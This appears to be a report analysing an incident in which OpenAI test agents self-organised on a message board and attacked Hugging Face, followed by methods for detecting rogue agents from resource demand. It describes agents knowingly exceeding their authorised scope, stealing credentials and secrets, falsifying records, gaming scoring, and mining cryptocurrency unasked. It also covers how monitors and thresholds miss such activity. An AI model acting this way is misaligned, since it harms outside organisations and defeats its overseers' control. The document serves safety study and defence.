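While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became busier. The agents it instructed often passed work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

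PHASEONE[big] had considerable influence, but most assignments came from other agents, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The board's founder apparently began the search for Hugging Face credentials. Two other agents, JAN183411 and LILY, took leading roles once the attack was under way. JAN183411 gained its role because it was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Only a quarter of the 100 agents in the table gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining.

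The agents on the board made up conventions for authority as they went along. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, tell others to hold off, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. In one team, the agent that owned a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to write there. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. A different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, which made the chance to object nearly worthless.

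Another weakness was that anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, although at least one accepted a signed message without checking it.

The phrase "without central command" is therefore accurate in that no agent controlled the group, but it could wrongly suggest that all the agents were equal. Activity fell steeply after the coordinators stopped on July 12, but many ordinary members stopped in the same minutes, so we cannot tell whether the group depended on its coordinators.

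### Warnings and responses

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents before the attack. The table shows the time from each warning to July 11, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data, and to July 19, when OpenAI began stopping the runs.

| Date | Warning | Response | Days to the attack | Days to July 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Staff see an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported | 46 | 54 |
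| June 27 | A security tool detects a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 | 22 |
| July 4 | The store fails under sustained agent activity | OpenAI investigates on July 5, rebuilds the store by July 6 and resumes tests on July 7 | 7 | 15 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI contacts it on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data | 5 days after | 3 |
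| July 19 | A security tool detects unusual account activity | OpenAI begins stopping the runs the same day | 8 days after | 0 |

The warnings of May 26 and June 27 reached people who could have acted on them. The failure to act on the second warning is harder to excuse because the responders had identified both the test and the message board. Eight days later, during the repair of the store, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. Others in the company had the necessary information, but it had not reached these leaders.

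OpenAI responded quickly to the outage. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5 and had the new store running less than five and a half hours later. But they treated the problem as a compromised server. They closed the routes that agents had used but did not change the impossible tasks, the long budgets or the model's habits. If they had recognised that a group of agents was trying to organise, they might have waited longer than a day before restarting the tests.

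At other times, OpenAI seems to have had no warning. It reports none for the first 14 days of the May board. More seriously, its timeline lists no internal alert for nearly 11 days after the first entry on the July board, until July 19. In that time, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and attacked another company.

The agents left traces in the store that could have been measured. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store on July 20, it held about 20 million entries, including 1.2 million messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. Wijk and colleagues sampled the remaining entries and judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. OpenAI does not describe any alarm being triggered by this activity, and it now plans to detect unusual traffic volumes.

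OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act, which it had previously applied mostly to its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI developed the system knowing what had happened, and it does not report how many false alarms the same settings would have produced.

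If the two boards are treated as one case, 68 days passed between the note of May 12 and the detection of July 19, and for the last 54 of those days somebody at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. OpenAI mostly failed to act on the signals it had about the May board, but it had few signals about the July board beyond what it should have remembered about the earlier one.

Hugging Face's disclosure came too late to prevent the attack, but making the connection sooner could still have helped OpenAI. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. They then took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and 17:37, when responders started stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys.

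On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI does not say when they found it, so it is unclear whether the two companies could have made the connection on July 17.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its account of these signals is the only detailed one, because Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident.

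### Rogue agents, or agents following their training?

The case against calling the agents rogue is that they did what their training had rewarded, in an environment with weak security. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the July test was scored. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in Fortune, they found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one cause of the behaviour.

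Suppose an agent scores 1 for passing, 0 for failing and −c for being caught cheating. If it can't solve its task honestly, cheating raises its average score when the chance of getting away with it is above c/(1 + c). That chance must be more than half if c is 1, but any chance is enough if there is no penalty.

A test normally measures a model without changing it, so the scoring of one test cannot be the whole cause, and the agents must have had the inclination beforehand. OpenAI's review of its training supports this. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model, and that in one run, agents also increasingly probed their surroundings.

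The criticism of the security is also fair. Thousands of agents shared one login to a store that was not designed to keep its users apart, and OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its products. OpenAI had good reason to remove safeguards from the models, because it wanted to measure their full capabilities, but for the same reason it should have strengthened the security around them.

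Wijk and colleagues, however, found that agents often recognised their actions were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems exceeded the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

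A few agents held back. One refused to join, calling the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. None of the agents warned a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

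The transcripts make it hard to argue that the agents misunderstood their instructions, but they don't refute Knox. Training can produce an agent that recognises a limit and crosses it anyway, if doing so has been rewarded before. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully explain their actions. Under this report's definition, the agents were rogue on either interpretation, because they acted against the system's limits.

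The remedy depends on how one interprets the incident. If security was the main problem, better sandboxes would be enough. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but has since concluded that models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. These experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they suggest that the same model can behave very differently with different instructions.

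### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded the May board, the events of July 19, and checking OpenAI's own report. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

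The investigators' data for the week of the attack are fairly complete. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find.

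The greater weakness is that no human could read so much text, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. Some of their searches covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, including the one on whether agents knew they were exceeding their task. That sample is enough to show that many knew, but too small to estimate the proportion.

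Later reports have added context without changing the main figures. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (November 2026) still gives about 1,200 participants and 700 attackers, with the same caveats about missing data and AI-assisted analysis. The article that Financiarul summarises places the attack among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

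## Which resource demands reveal a rogue agent

The agents at OpenAI left about 20 million entries in the package store, and whoever ran the store could have counted them without reading any messages. Such counts are easy to collect, and an agent can do very little without using a countable resource. But harmless work uses the same resources, which makes the counts harder to interpret.

### The signals, resource by resource

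| Resource | Who can measure it | What rogue behaviour might change | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Owner of the machine | Load continues when the agent has no work | A large batch job |
| Memory | Owner of the machine | Steady growth, or extra copies of a program | A leak, or a cache filling up |
| Storage writes | Operator of the store | Many entries that no task needs | Detailed logging, or a backup |
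| Network destinations | Operator of the network or firewall | Connections to unfamiliar addresses | A software update, or a new supplier |
| Network volume | Operator of the network or firewall | More data going out | Moving data to another site |
| Service calls | Operator of the service | More calls, or new kinds of call | More users, or retries after a fault |
| Model tokens | Model provider and account holder | More tokens for the same finished work | Harder tasks |
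| New processes | Owner of the machine | Programs that no task calls for | Scheduled maintenance |
| Requests for credentials | The service that issues them | Requests for access outside the task | A new project, or an expired password |
| Spending | Account holder and provider | Charges rise without more finished work | A price increase |

Operators can rule out some innocent causes by comparing resource demand with finished work. Suppose a group of agents completes 100 jobs a day and uses five million tokens, or 50,000 per job. If jobs and tokens both double, business is probably growing. If only the tokens double, the agents are using the extra tokens for something else, or the jobs have become harder. This comparison would probably have exposed the impossible tasks at OpenAI, because agents spent long budgets on them without solving them.

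The size of a change in resource demand does not always show whether an agent's behaviour is harmful. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. During the trial, the agent reorganised its work unprompted and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. It also invented a phone number instead of asking for the correct one, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs afterwards. An alarm on spending would have flagged the harmless saving but not the invented phone number, which took almost no resources to produce.

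Spending is easy to track because the provider already records it, but many customers look at the bill too late. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes thefts of AI model access that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 within a day, and the largest losses reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. At $100,000 a day, a company that checks its account weekly could lose $700,000 before it notices. In another case, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours. Even two million calls would average 23 per second, so counting calls could have revealed the theft long before a weekly account check.

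Network destinations can expose an agent even when it is allowed to use the internet. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Staff discovered this on July 28, 2026, when they detected unusual traffic through Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom. They stopped the tests within about an hour. An agent in a simulated hacking exercise seldom needs Tor, although many people use it legitimately.

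Software can also disguise its demand for resources. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* analyses a program that attackers tried to install through a decoy AI server. The program mines cryptocurrency, performing calculations in return for digital coins. It limits itself to 50% of the processor, uses a name like that of a routine Linux component, runs from memory instead of the disk, and routes its traffic through other infected machines so that defenders cannot block a known mining address. These measures weaken four of the signals in the table, but mining still requires processor time. A machine that should be idle at night would be half busy, and the limit costs the attackers about half their potential earnings.

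### Load on a shared service

A group of agents can be easier to detect than any of its members. Suppose 1,200 agents each send a service an average of two requests per minute, and each agent's count per minute has a standard deviation of about two. Each agent then starts checking the service for messages from the others, which adds one request every two minutes.

For a single agent, this increase of half a request per minute is a quarter of the normal variation. For the whole group, the total rises from 2,400 requests per minute to 3,000. If the agents vary independently, their ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total normally varies by 2 × √1,200, or about 69 requests per minute. The increase of 600 is nearly nine times that. In general, adding up n independent agents makes the same change in each agent √n times larger relative to the normal variation.

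The calculation depends heavily on the agents' demands being independent. If the agents share a schedule or a stream of customers, they get busy together and their variations no longer cancel. With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two agents, the normal variation of the total grows from 69 to about 540, and an increase of 600 no longer stands out. The operator can recover some of the signal by comparing the total with whatever drives it, such as the number of customers.

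Utilisation measures how much of a service's capacity the requests use. It is the arrival rate multiplied by the service time:

u = λ × S

Here λ is the number of requests per second and S is the average time the server spends on each. If S is 10 milliseconds, the original 2,400 requests per minute (40 per second) keep the server busy 40% of the time. At 3,000 requests per minute, utilisation is 50%.

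The response time R, which includes waiting, follows from a short argument. A new request has to wait for the requests already there and then needs S for itself. On average there are λ × R requests in the system, and each takes S, so R = S + λRS = S + uR. Solving for R gives

R = S / (1 − u)

The formula applies to the simplest queue, in which requests arrive at random, service times vary widely, and one server handles requests in order.

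| Requests per second | Utilisation | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 17 ms |
| 50 | 50% | 20 ms |
| 80 | 80% | 50 ms |
| 90 | 90% | 100 ms |
| 99 | 99% | 1 second |

Slowdown is therefore a late signal. When the 1,200 agents start checking for messages, demand rises by a quarter, but the average response slows by only about three milliseconds, which no user would notice. An operator who waits for responses to take 100 milliseconds will not be alerted until demand has more than doubled. After that there is little time to react, since another 10% of demand makes responses ten times slower. More regular service times shorten the delays, but delays still rise steeply as the system nears capacity. If every request takes exactly 10 milliseconds to process, the average response at 90% utilisation is 55 milliseconds instead of 100.

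An outage comes later still. OpenAI's package store failed 53 days after an agent had left the first note there.

Many services also start more servers whenever utilisation gets high, which hides the slowdown. Response times stay flat while the number of servers and the bill go up, so an operator who watches only response times may never see the change.

Utilisation also depends on how much work each request causes, so counting requests is not enough. If the rate stays at 40 per second but the average request needs 20 milliseconds of work instead of 10, utilisation doubles to 80% and the response time rises from 17 to 100 milliseconds.

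Total load is a poor way to detect a group that is just forming. In its first three hours, the July board at OpenAI received about one message every nine seconds, too few to notice in the total for a service that handles 40 requests per second. The messages might have stood out in a separate count of writes, because agents used the package store mainly to download software and presumably had little other reason to write to it.

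### Signals that agents send about themselves

An operator can also ask each agent to report its own condition. Sterritt and Hinchey's *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* describes two signals for doing this in autonomic systems and proposes a third. NASA, where Hinchey worked, wanted spacecraft to manage themselves because a radio exchange with a distant craft can take 40 minutes or more.

A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A pulse adds the component's assessment of its own health and how urgently it needs attention. NASA tried a similar idea on its Deep Space 1 mission, where the spacecraft sent a tone to indicate whether its condition was nominal, interesting, important or urgent. Engineers no longer had to download and study all its measurements, but this made them less familiar with how the spacecraft normally behaved. Sterritt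 and Hinchey conclude that quick health signals need a slower supply of summarised data alongside them.

The proposed "stay alive" signal gives an agent permission to keep running. The agent shuts down when the signal stops arriving, so nobody has to reach it with an order to stop. Sterritt and Hinchey took the idea from apoptosis, in which a cell destroys itself unless it keeps receiving chemical signals not to.

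The main example is a planned NASA mission in which 1,000 small spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. Worker craft would carry the instruments, and "rulers" would coordinate them. If a worker operated incorrectly or caused undesirable emergent behaviour with other workers, and could not repair itself, the ruler would withdraw its permission.

Permission that expires also guards against agents that outlive their purpose. Sterritt and Hinchey retell the story of a retired mail server. A few years later, somebody gave its name to a new computer, and mail that had waited on other machines for up to three years arrived. A forgotten agent could return in the same way with valid credentials and, for example, install an obsolete upgrade that brings down a network.

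*Systems, Methods, and Apparatus for Otoacoustic Protection of Autonomic Systems* (Hinchey and Sterritt, 2012), a later NASA patent, sets out the decisions as flowcharts. A manager receives an agent's heartbeat and pulse and checks them for an alarm condition. If there is none, or if the agent can recover, the manager renews the permission. A milder version uses a "stay-awake" signal, whose withdrawal puts an agent to sleep instead of destroying it. A mistake then does much less harm, and the agent's memory is preserved for investigators.

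None of these signals proves that an agent is behaving well. A rogue agent can send a perfect heartbeat, because a heartbeat shows only that the agent is running. It may also send a healthy pulse, either because it is concealing a problem or because it has not detected one. The query tuner and the backup planner that competed for a disk would both have reported good health throughout, as would most members of a rogue collective. A manager who decides on permissions therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the resource demands in the table.

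An agent might also ignore the loss of its permission. A safer design enforces that loss from outside the agent, for example with a login that expires every few minutes unless the manager renews it. An agent that has collected other credentials, as the ones at OpenAI did, could still carry on.

The mechanism can also shut down an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose 1,200 agents each expect a permission message every ten seconds, and 1% of the messages get lost independently of one another. The number of wrongful shutdowns depends on how many messages in a row an agent is allowed to miss.

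| Missed messages that trigger shutdown | Wrongful shutdowns | Longest time a rogue agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 100,000 a day | 10 seconds |
| 2 | About 1,000 a day | 20 seconds |
| 3 | About 10 a day | 30 seconds |
| 4 | One every ten days | 40 seconds |

Waiting for a few more messages is worthwhile here, but it helps only when messages are lost independently. If the manager crashes, every agent misses every message and the whole group stops within a minute. An attacker can cause the same outage by blocking the permission messages, or keep a rogue agent running by forging them.

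Sterritt and Hinchey offered "stay alive" only as a concept, partly because agents had no agreed security standard. They thought it was more practical for NASA, which runs its missions in a private, trusted environment, than for agents in general. A company that runs language-model agents on a shared network has less reason than NASA to trust its environment, since its agents may read messages from strangers.

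### Two cases of cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of these signals because it turns processor time directly into money and can run on any machine. There are two recent cases, one in which nobody asked for the mining and another in which people wrote the instructions for it.

An Alibaba team discovered the first case while training ROME, an agent that writes software. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations by the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an intruder or a mistake in its network rules.

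The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions. In one instance, it had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone there control the machine. It had also diverted some of the team's GPUs, the processors on which AI models run, to mining. Neither action was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

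Processor load would have been a poor signal in this case. *Let It Flow* explains that demand for GPUs in this kind of training surges after each update of the model and falls off while the last few attempts finish. The training software also moves GPUs between jobs to keep them busy, so a busy GPU would not have seemed unusual. But a training server has few reasons to contact a mining service, which is probably why the first warning came from the network.

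The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, though the only account comes from its developers. They interpret the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools on its own. That may be right, but the timing records do not establish why the agent started mining.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack program that Symantec's researchers reported on October 21, 2026. The program has a "Skynet" mode, which its operators named after the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. It searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan its attacks. Its instructions direct the model to find targets, steal data and passwords, and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. People built the program and chose its goals,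 so the models it uses are what this report calls hijacked agents.

Symantec obtained the instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The operators sent it their entire prompt, including about 74 tool definitions. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that installs mining software and hides it on servers for security cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy did not run the attackers' tools.

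Symantec therefore captured instructions to mine, not mining itself. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says that the agent deployed miners and stole credentials, which goes beyond this evidence. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, relaying a report in The Register, says the researchers had no evidence that the tool had been used in real large-scale attacks.

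If the program worked as designed, it would use resources belonging to several victims at once. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for tokens or processing time, and the owner of a camera server would see the processor load, but neither would see the whole operation. TechRadar quotes Symantec's view that the tool seemed "meant to sustain itself", since each break-in could provide access to models for the next one. This positive feedback loop would make total demand grow even if each victim's share stayed small.

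The decoy also shows that total traffic can reveal activity that is hard to spot from individual senders. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, so the average address sent about six at most. Six requests from one address would hardly stand out on an ordinary service, but a decoy has no legitimate users, so its baseline is zero and every request is suspicious. Most of these requests came from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys, and it's unclear how many were related to Skynet.

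Either kind of mining would look much the same to a network operator, with a busy processor and connections to unfamiliar addresses. These signs would justify stopping the program, but the operator couldn't tell from them whether an agent had started mining by itself, an attacker had told it to, or an employee was mining for personal gain. The Alibaba team began with the wrong explanation, as OpenAI did when its package store failed. In both mining cases, the origin became clear only from text, which was the agent's logs in the Alibaba case and the operators' prompt in the Symantec case.

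### Reading the traces from outside

Only a system's owner, its provider or a victim can measure the signals in the table. Bollinger and colleagues, writing for the research group Arcadia Impact, ask what an outsider could detect. They hypothesise that reliably identifying a rogue AI requires watching its outputs, its infrastructure spending and the setting in which people use it at the same time. They expect infrastructure to be informative because an agent can make its words look normal but still needs computing power.

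Traces fall into three groups by who can reach them. Open traces are available to anyone, semi-open traces require access to a network or platform, and closed traces require the owner's permission or legal powers. How much an outsider can see depends on where the agent runs.

| Where the agent runs | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| In an organisation's own cloud account | Almost nothing, unless somebody leaves a log or dashboard exposed |
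| Inside a vendor's product | The vendor's general security record and any published list of its software components |
| On a local machine, with a model in the cloud | Connections to the model provider |
| Entirely on a local machine | Almost nothing, apart from leaks and flaws in public code |

The most promising trace of a rogue agent is its traffic to model providers. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and some designs need 72 or more. Only a few companies run such models at scale, so an escaped agent that depends on one of these models has to contact a provider for every step of its reasoning. The expert called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

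That is one expert's judgement, and the paper gives reasons for caution. So many legitimate programs now contact model providers that volume alone is not a reliable signal. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75, which would not stand out among a provider's other customers. A group of 1,200 such agents would cost $90,000 a day, but if it spread its calls over many stolen accounts, the provider would see that total only if it recognised the agents as one group. An agent that can do its work with a model on its own machine avoids the providers altogether.

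The other experts were less optimistic about automatic detection. A security engineer recalled years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour on servers and browsers and said, "we never really succeeded at that." In this engineer's experience, descriptions of known attacks written by hand worked better. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended watching agents the same way as human attackers. This is sensible advice for an operator, who has to stop unauthorised mining whether an agent or a person is responsible.

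A repaired security flaw seems to be weaker evidence of a rogue agent than Bollinger and colleagues suggest. They expect a rogue agent to break into a machine and then repair the flaw it used, so that no later attacker can follow, and they see no direct parallel in human behaviour. But Help Net Security describes a server on which human operators ran an AI attack system and kept scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors. Those operators were apparently also keeping rivals out, so a repair would not show that an agent had acted alone.

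Bollinger and colleagues state that nobody has validated their proposal against a real incident. It rests on published literature and 14 interviews, only four of which concerned infrastructure. They published it on June 23, 2026, 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring traffic to model providers would probably not have helped then, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, and its agents had no need to contact a model elsewhere. The trace visible to outsiders appeared at Hugging Face. One interviewee had expected agents that misuse access inside an institution to leave traces at the victim, and warned that these may stay hidden unless the victim reports them, as Hugging Face did.

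## How statistical tests turn resource demand into an early warning

A count of requests or tokens becomes a warning only after someone decides how much is normal and how large a departure justifies action. If the limit is too low, operators get so many false alarms that they stop looking, but if it is too high, they may not learn of a rogue group until its victims report it. Statistical tests let operators balance these risks with known error rates, as long as the tests' assumptions roughly hold.

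### Building a baseline

Suppose a service receives an average of 60 requests per minute at night and 140 by day, with a standard deviation of 10 at any given hour. Over the whole day the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 41, nearly all of it from the daily cycle. A limit three standard deviations above that mean would be 224, so night traffic could more than triple without triggering an alarm. With a separate baseline for the night, the same rule sets the limit at 90.

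The test also needs to adjust for workload. Past records might show that the service gets about 20 requests per minute when idle, plus 0.8 for every job in progress. The operator then expects 100 requests per minute with 100 jobs and 140 with 150 jobs, and tests the difference between the actual and expected counts. A count of 140 is normal with 150 jobs but 40 too high with 100. The number of jobs has to come from a source the agents don't control, such as customers' orders, because agents that can create jobs can raise the expected count.

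A single agent's resource demand depends more on the kind of job than on the time of day. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded processor and memory use in 144 runs of coding tasks. They contrast coding agents, which alternate between quiet periods and bursts, with ordinary online services, which have steady demand with a daily cycle. An agent typically held about 185 megabytes of memory, then jumped to between 500 megabytes and two gigabytes while it ran tests or installed software. In the most extreme run, the peak was 15.4 times the average. The bursts last only a second or two, so one snapshot per minute would miss nearly all of them. Operators should instead record each minute's total or maximum.

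Repetition is a poor sign of trouble because it is so common. An agent issued the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of runs with one model and 97% with the other. Runs of the same task also varied. Three runs of one task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Token use varies just as much. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave 500 software repair tasks to eight models, four times each. Of the four runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and the largest gap was a factor of 30. The models also used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. An agent stuck on an impossible task, as many at OpenAI were,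 is therefore likely to use a lot of tokens whether or not it does anything forbidden.

The cost of a new task is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that experts' ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly, and that the models underestimated their own use. A trial run gives a better estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that one run costing eleven cents predicted spending on the same task, under different instructions and effort settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement.

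Averaging over many runs narrows the baseline further. Peak memory in Zheng and colleagues' tasks had a standard deviation of 147% of the mean, so a single run is almost useless as a signal. If the tasks are independent, the average over 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean.

### A fixed limit and a cumulative sum

The simplest test flags any reading above a fixed limit, and it usually misses a small rise, even one that lasts for hours. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

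S = max(0, S + x − mean − k)

Here x is the latest reading, and the S on the right is the previous value of S, which starts at zero. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from piling up, and operators usually set it to half the smallest rise they want to catch. The test signals an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

This example uses a mean of 100 requests per minute, a standard deviation of 10, k = 5 and an alarm level of 50. In the following series, demand rises after the second minute.

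| Minute | Reading | Reading − 105 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 118 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 109 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 121 | 16 | 33 |
| 6 | 112 | 7 | 40 |
| 7 | 119 | 14 | 54 |

The test flags the series in minute 7, although no reading reached 130, the usual limit of three standard deviations. An investigator can also use the last zero to estimate when the change began and start reading the logs there. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same rule to find where the hostile part of a prompt begins.

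If demand rises to 115 and stays there, S grows by 10 per minute on average and takes just under six minutes on average to reach the alarm level of 50. This is longer than the five minutes its growth rate implies, because S moves in uneven steps and usually overshoots the alarm level. The fixed limit of 130 takes 15 minutes on average to trigger an alarm, because only 6.7% of readings exceed it at the new level of demand.

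| Lasting rise to | Average delay, cumulative sum | Average delay, limit of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 38 minutes | 161 minutes |
| 110 | 10 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 115 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 120 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 130 | 2.6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| No rise (false alarm) | One every 16 hours | One every 12 hours |

The cumulative sum detects small rises much faster and gives slightly fewer false alarms, about 1.5 a day against 1.9 for the fixed limit. The fixed limit detects large jumps a little faster, so it makes sense to run both.

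Even 1.5 false alarms a day is too many for a team that watches hundreds of series. Raising the alarm level from 50 to 80 cuts them to one every 13 days and adds only three minutes to the delay in detecting a rise to 115. The fixed limit would have to go up to about 139 to match that false alarm rate, and its average delay would grow to about two hours.

The detection delay of Page's cumulative sum test grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites proofs that every detector has a minimum delay for a given false-alarm rate, and that Page's test approaches this minimum as false alarms become rare. The proofs apply when the operator knows how readings behave both before and after the change. The paper also describes an experiment on detecting when a language model starts to make things up. A trained version of the test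 took 11 to 13 tokens to detect this in the cases it caught, while a detector that scored each token separately took 31 at the same false-alarm rate.

The delays and false-alarm rates in the table assume that readings follow a normal distribution and that each minute's deviation is independent of the last. Real traffic often stays high for a while, and if the baseline doesn't account for this, S accumulates the error just as it accumulates rogue demand. For example, if a busy lunch hour runs 10 requests above the baseline, S grows by five a minute and the test flags it within about ten minutes, although nothing is wrong.

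### Tests on working agents

So far, few studies have tested these methods on real agents. One of the larger ones, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), applied cumulative sums to 2,823 agent runs, most of which had either deliberately inserted failures or no failures. The monitor tracked what the agent wrote, how certain the model was of its words, and details of each action, such as the tool used, the length of the output and any error. Only some of these measurements reflect resource demand. It is also unclear how realistic the runs were, because Dubey says in one place that 770 used real tools and in another that all of them did.

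Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but no more than 20% of agents that had received the wrong document, which behave much like agents with the right one.

Detection also depended on how long a run continued after the failure began. Dubey compared a detector that accumulates evidence with one that judges each step separately. The accumulating detector caught 9 percentage points more failures when the run continued for at most three steps, and 40 points more when it continued for nine or more. In a collection of runs from another project, 61% of failures lasted no more than three steps, and the monitor caught under 5% of all failures. Rogue behaviour that ends within a few steps may leave too little evidence to accumulate.

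A monitor calibrated on one model performed about as well as chance on a second model with the same tasks and tools, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again with a baseline from the second model, so an operator has to collect a new baseline whenever the model changes.

Where an exact rule exists, it may work better than a statistical test. Dubey used the data that agents had received to recalculate the totals they reported. This check caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. With only 63 healthy runs, the check's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. Few such rules would cover a group of agents that organises itself, since nobody knows beforehand what it will do.

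Other tests use artificial agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a detector of unauthorised agents on company computers, using small programs that imitate agents without calling a real model. These programs are easy to detect, according to the paper, because their signals are always present. One that is harder to detect calls its provider every ten seconds and closes the connection after five, so a single snapshot would catch it about half the time.

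These tests and the studies of token and memory use did not include any group of agents that organised itself. The studies also measured separate tasks lasting minutes, so an operator can't use them to learn how a large group's demand varies over a normal week.

### Pooling many agents

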